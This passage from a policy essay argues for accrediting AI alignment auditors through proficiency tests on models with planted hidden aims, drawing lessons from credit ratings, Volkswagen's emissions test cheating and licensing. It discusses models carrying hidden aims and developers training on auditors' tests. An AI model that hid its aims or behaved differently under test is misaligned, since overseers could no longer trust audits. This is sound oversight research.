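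**Incumbents write the rules.** In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using credit ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed. It recognized Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch without publishing criteria for newcomers. It admitted four more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

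The agencies had decades of experience with company bonds. When they later rated complex mortgage securities, which they understood much less well, their official status covered those ratings too. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

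Official recognition was only one cause of the credit rating agencies' failure on mortgage securities. The sellers of the securities paid for the ratings, and almost everyone was too optimistic about house prices. But recognition made the agencies hard to replace. Congress opened the market to more competition in 2006, yet the same three agencies still issue more than 90% of ratings. An alignment auditor's accreditation should therefore not carry over automatically to a new kind of model.

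SB 813 carried a similar risk at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) noted that the bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers the bill would create. Fathom thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

**Developers train models to pass.** Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of them had software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions while the cars were being driven.

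Carmakers could also exploit the test without breaking the law. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, new European cars' real carbon dioxide emissions were about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and 42% above in 2015. AI developers may gain an unfair advantage on a test without meaning to, if published scenarios end up in their training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers promise not to train on auditors' tests, and that auditors put distinctive markers in the tests so they can later check whether a model was trained on them. These precautions help, but auditors will still need new tests.

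**A certificate can bring legal protection.** The first version of SB 813 would have protected everyone involved with a certified AI product from lawsuits over injuries, unless they had caused the harm intentionally. The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. The committee expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards, and developers to take a "check-the-box" approach to safety. Legislators later removed the protection.

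### Does licensing improve quality?

Studies of licensed occupations mostly support waiting. In 2015 the White House reviewed research on American licensing, which then covered more than a quarter of workers. Stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies, and with higher prices, by between 3% and 16%, in nine of 11. CalChamber's warning about fees is therefore reasonable.

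However, most of these studies compare stricter rules with looser ones in established occupations. Midwifery in the early 20th century is a closer match, because governments were licensing a job that many people did without training. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

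A likely reason is that regulators already knew some practices that saved lives, such as washing hands, and could require midwives to learn them. Alignment auditors have a few such practices that accreditors can require now, such as reading a sample of the transcripts an AI judge has passed. Nobody yet has a method that reliably finds hidden aims, so accreditors can't require one.

### What waiting costs

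The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. If nobody accredits alignment auditors by then, developers will hire whoever is available. Stein and colleagues conclude from research on auditing that auditors tend to be lenient when the company they audit chooses them, because they want to be hired again. Without a test of competence, a careful auditor also has no good way to prove that it is worth a higher price.

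Private certificates may not solve this. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that rival schemes may compete by making their training cheaper and faster, and they want governments to set a minimum standard. An interviewee with a stake in certification admitted to Groves and colleagues that some certificates "just look nice" and that it was hard to tell which ones meant anything.

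A simple example shows how much a test could help. Suppose 20 firms offer alignment audits and five are good. The good ones find 80% of planted aims and raise false alarms on 10% of clean models. The other 15 find half the aims and raise false alarms on 35%. A developer picks one firm at random from those that meet some requirement:

| Requirement | Chance of picking a good firm |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25% |
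| Paperwork that every firm can produce | 25% |
| Finding at least four of five planted aims | About 57% |
| Finding at least 14 of 20 planted aims, with at most two false alarms on ten clean models | More than 90% |

Even the small test more than doubles the chance of getting a good firm. The paperwork check may be worse than no check, because it adds an official stamp but no information. The example assumes that success with planted aims predicts success with real ones, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the developer wants a good auditor.

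Bad practice can also become normal during the wait. National testing of Pap smear readers began 17 years after Congress ordered it, and a third of the pathologists who screened slides alone failed their first test. Some had presumably been misreading patients' slides for years.

Waiting may not produce validated methods either. Validation requires someone to build test models, persuade auditors to take part and pay for the work, and an accreditation scheme gives everyone a reason to do this. Without a scheme, people can keep arguing against required audits because there aren't enough good auditors, and while audits aren't required, there is little money to train more. By July 2026, California legislators had removed audit requirements from at least four AI bills. The Assembly committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could do the audits.

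BSA proposes building on international standards instead, and the international committee on AI has published more than 20. This would avoid a patchwork of state rules, but it could be slow. ISO 42001 was close to approval in July 2023, while the standard for the firms that certify companies against it appeared only in July 2025, and neither standard includes a test of a model's aims.

### Designs that limit the damage

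**Accreditation should expire.** SB 813's first version would have given certifiers three-year terms and let the state end them early if new technology made their methods obsolete. The enacted text, which CalMatters publishes, sets no expiry date, though designated auditors must report changes to their methods each year. The agency should add an expiry date because regulators find it much easier to let a weak accreditation lapse than to take it away.

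**One option is to accredit auditors' competence and leave their methods open.** Brundage and colleagues recommend setting durable goals and letting practices change. An accreditor could, for example, require auditors to show that their tests resemble real use, without specifying which software to use. This answers BSA's worry about favouring particular methods. But broad requirements can become meaningless. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said a certificate has to be general enough to survive changes in the field and precise enough to mean something.

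Proficiency tests should be compulsory. Testing auditors on models with planted flaws and on clean models makes broad requirements more concrete, because auditors can use any method but have to get results. Using new test models each round also makes it harder for auditors to keep using a method that has stopped working.

The accreditor should publish how often each organisation fails to detect a model's aims, how often it raises false alarms, and how often auditors agree when they see the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues want public reports on the state of the field at least quarterly. But publication works only if someone acts on it. Credit rating agencies now have to publish how their ratings performed, yet the largest three still dominate the market.

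**An audit should not shield a company from liability.** The enacted SB 813 contains no such shield, though courts can take an audit into account. BSA fears that letting courts do so will push companies to buy audits for legal protection. This might happen, and a company that wants protection will prefer a lenient auditor. Courts should therefore also hear how the auditor scored in its latest proficiency test.

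Compulsory testing is the most important of these, because without a test, an expiring accreditation would only make auditors fill in the same forms more often.

### When to move to the next stage

A scheme could start with the third position and move towards the first as evidence comes in. The thresholds below are proposals for an accreditor to adjust:

| Stage | What an auditor gets | Results needed before the next stage |
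| --- | --- | --- |
| Register | A public entry listing its staff, methods and past audits | In a trial round, the test clearly separates strong organisations from weak ones |
| Provisional accreditation | Status for 18 months, with published scores | Two rounds give similar results, and auditors who see the same evidence usually agree on serious findings |
| Full accreditation | Status for two years, which regulators may accept as evidence of competence | Scores on planted models predict scores on faults that nobody planted, and inspectors find serious deficiencies in fewer than 10% of real audits |
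| Legal requirement | Developers must use an accredited auditor | None, but the accreditor keeps testing |

The accreditor has to measure agreement carefully. Suppose two auditors each report a serious problem in 10% of cases. If they did so at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both found nothing. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

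kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A reasonable threshold is 0.6, which in this example would require the auditors to agree in about 93% of cases.

The last threshold would take the longest to meet. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of audits are seriously deficient, inspectors would need to examine 29 in a row without finding a serious deficiency. At ten inspections a year, that would take about three years, so an inspectorate that started in 2027 could not finish before 2030. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Until the threshold is met, the state's attorney general could treat provisional accreditation as one piece of evidence that an auditor is competent, while still accepting other evidence.

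The accreditor should also be able to scale the scheme back. If scores fell sharply on a new generation of models, the accreditor should limit existing accreditations to older models until auditors passed a new round. If almost every applicant passed, it should check whether the test had leaked or become too easy. If two rounds in a row could not separate strong auditors from weak ones, it should stop accrediting and go back to a register, because its certificate would no longer be evidence of skill.
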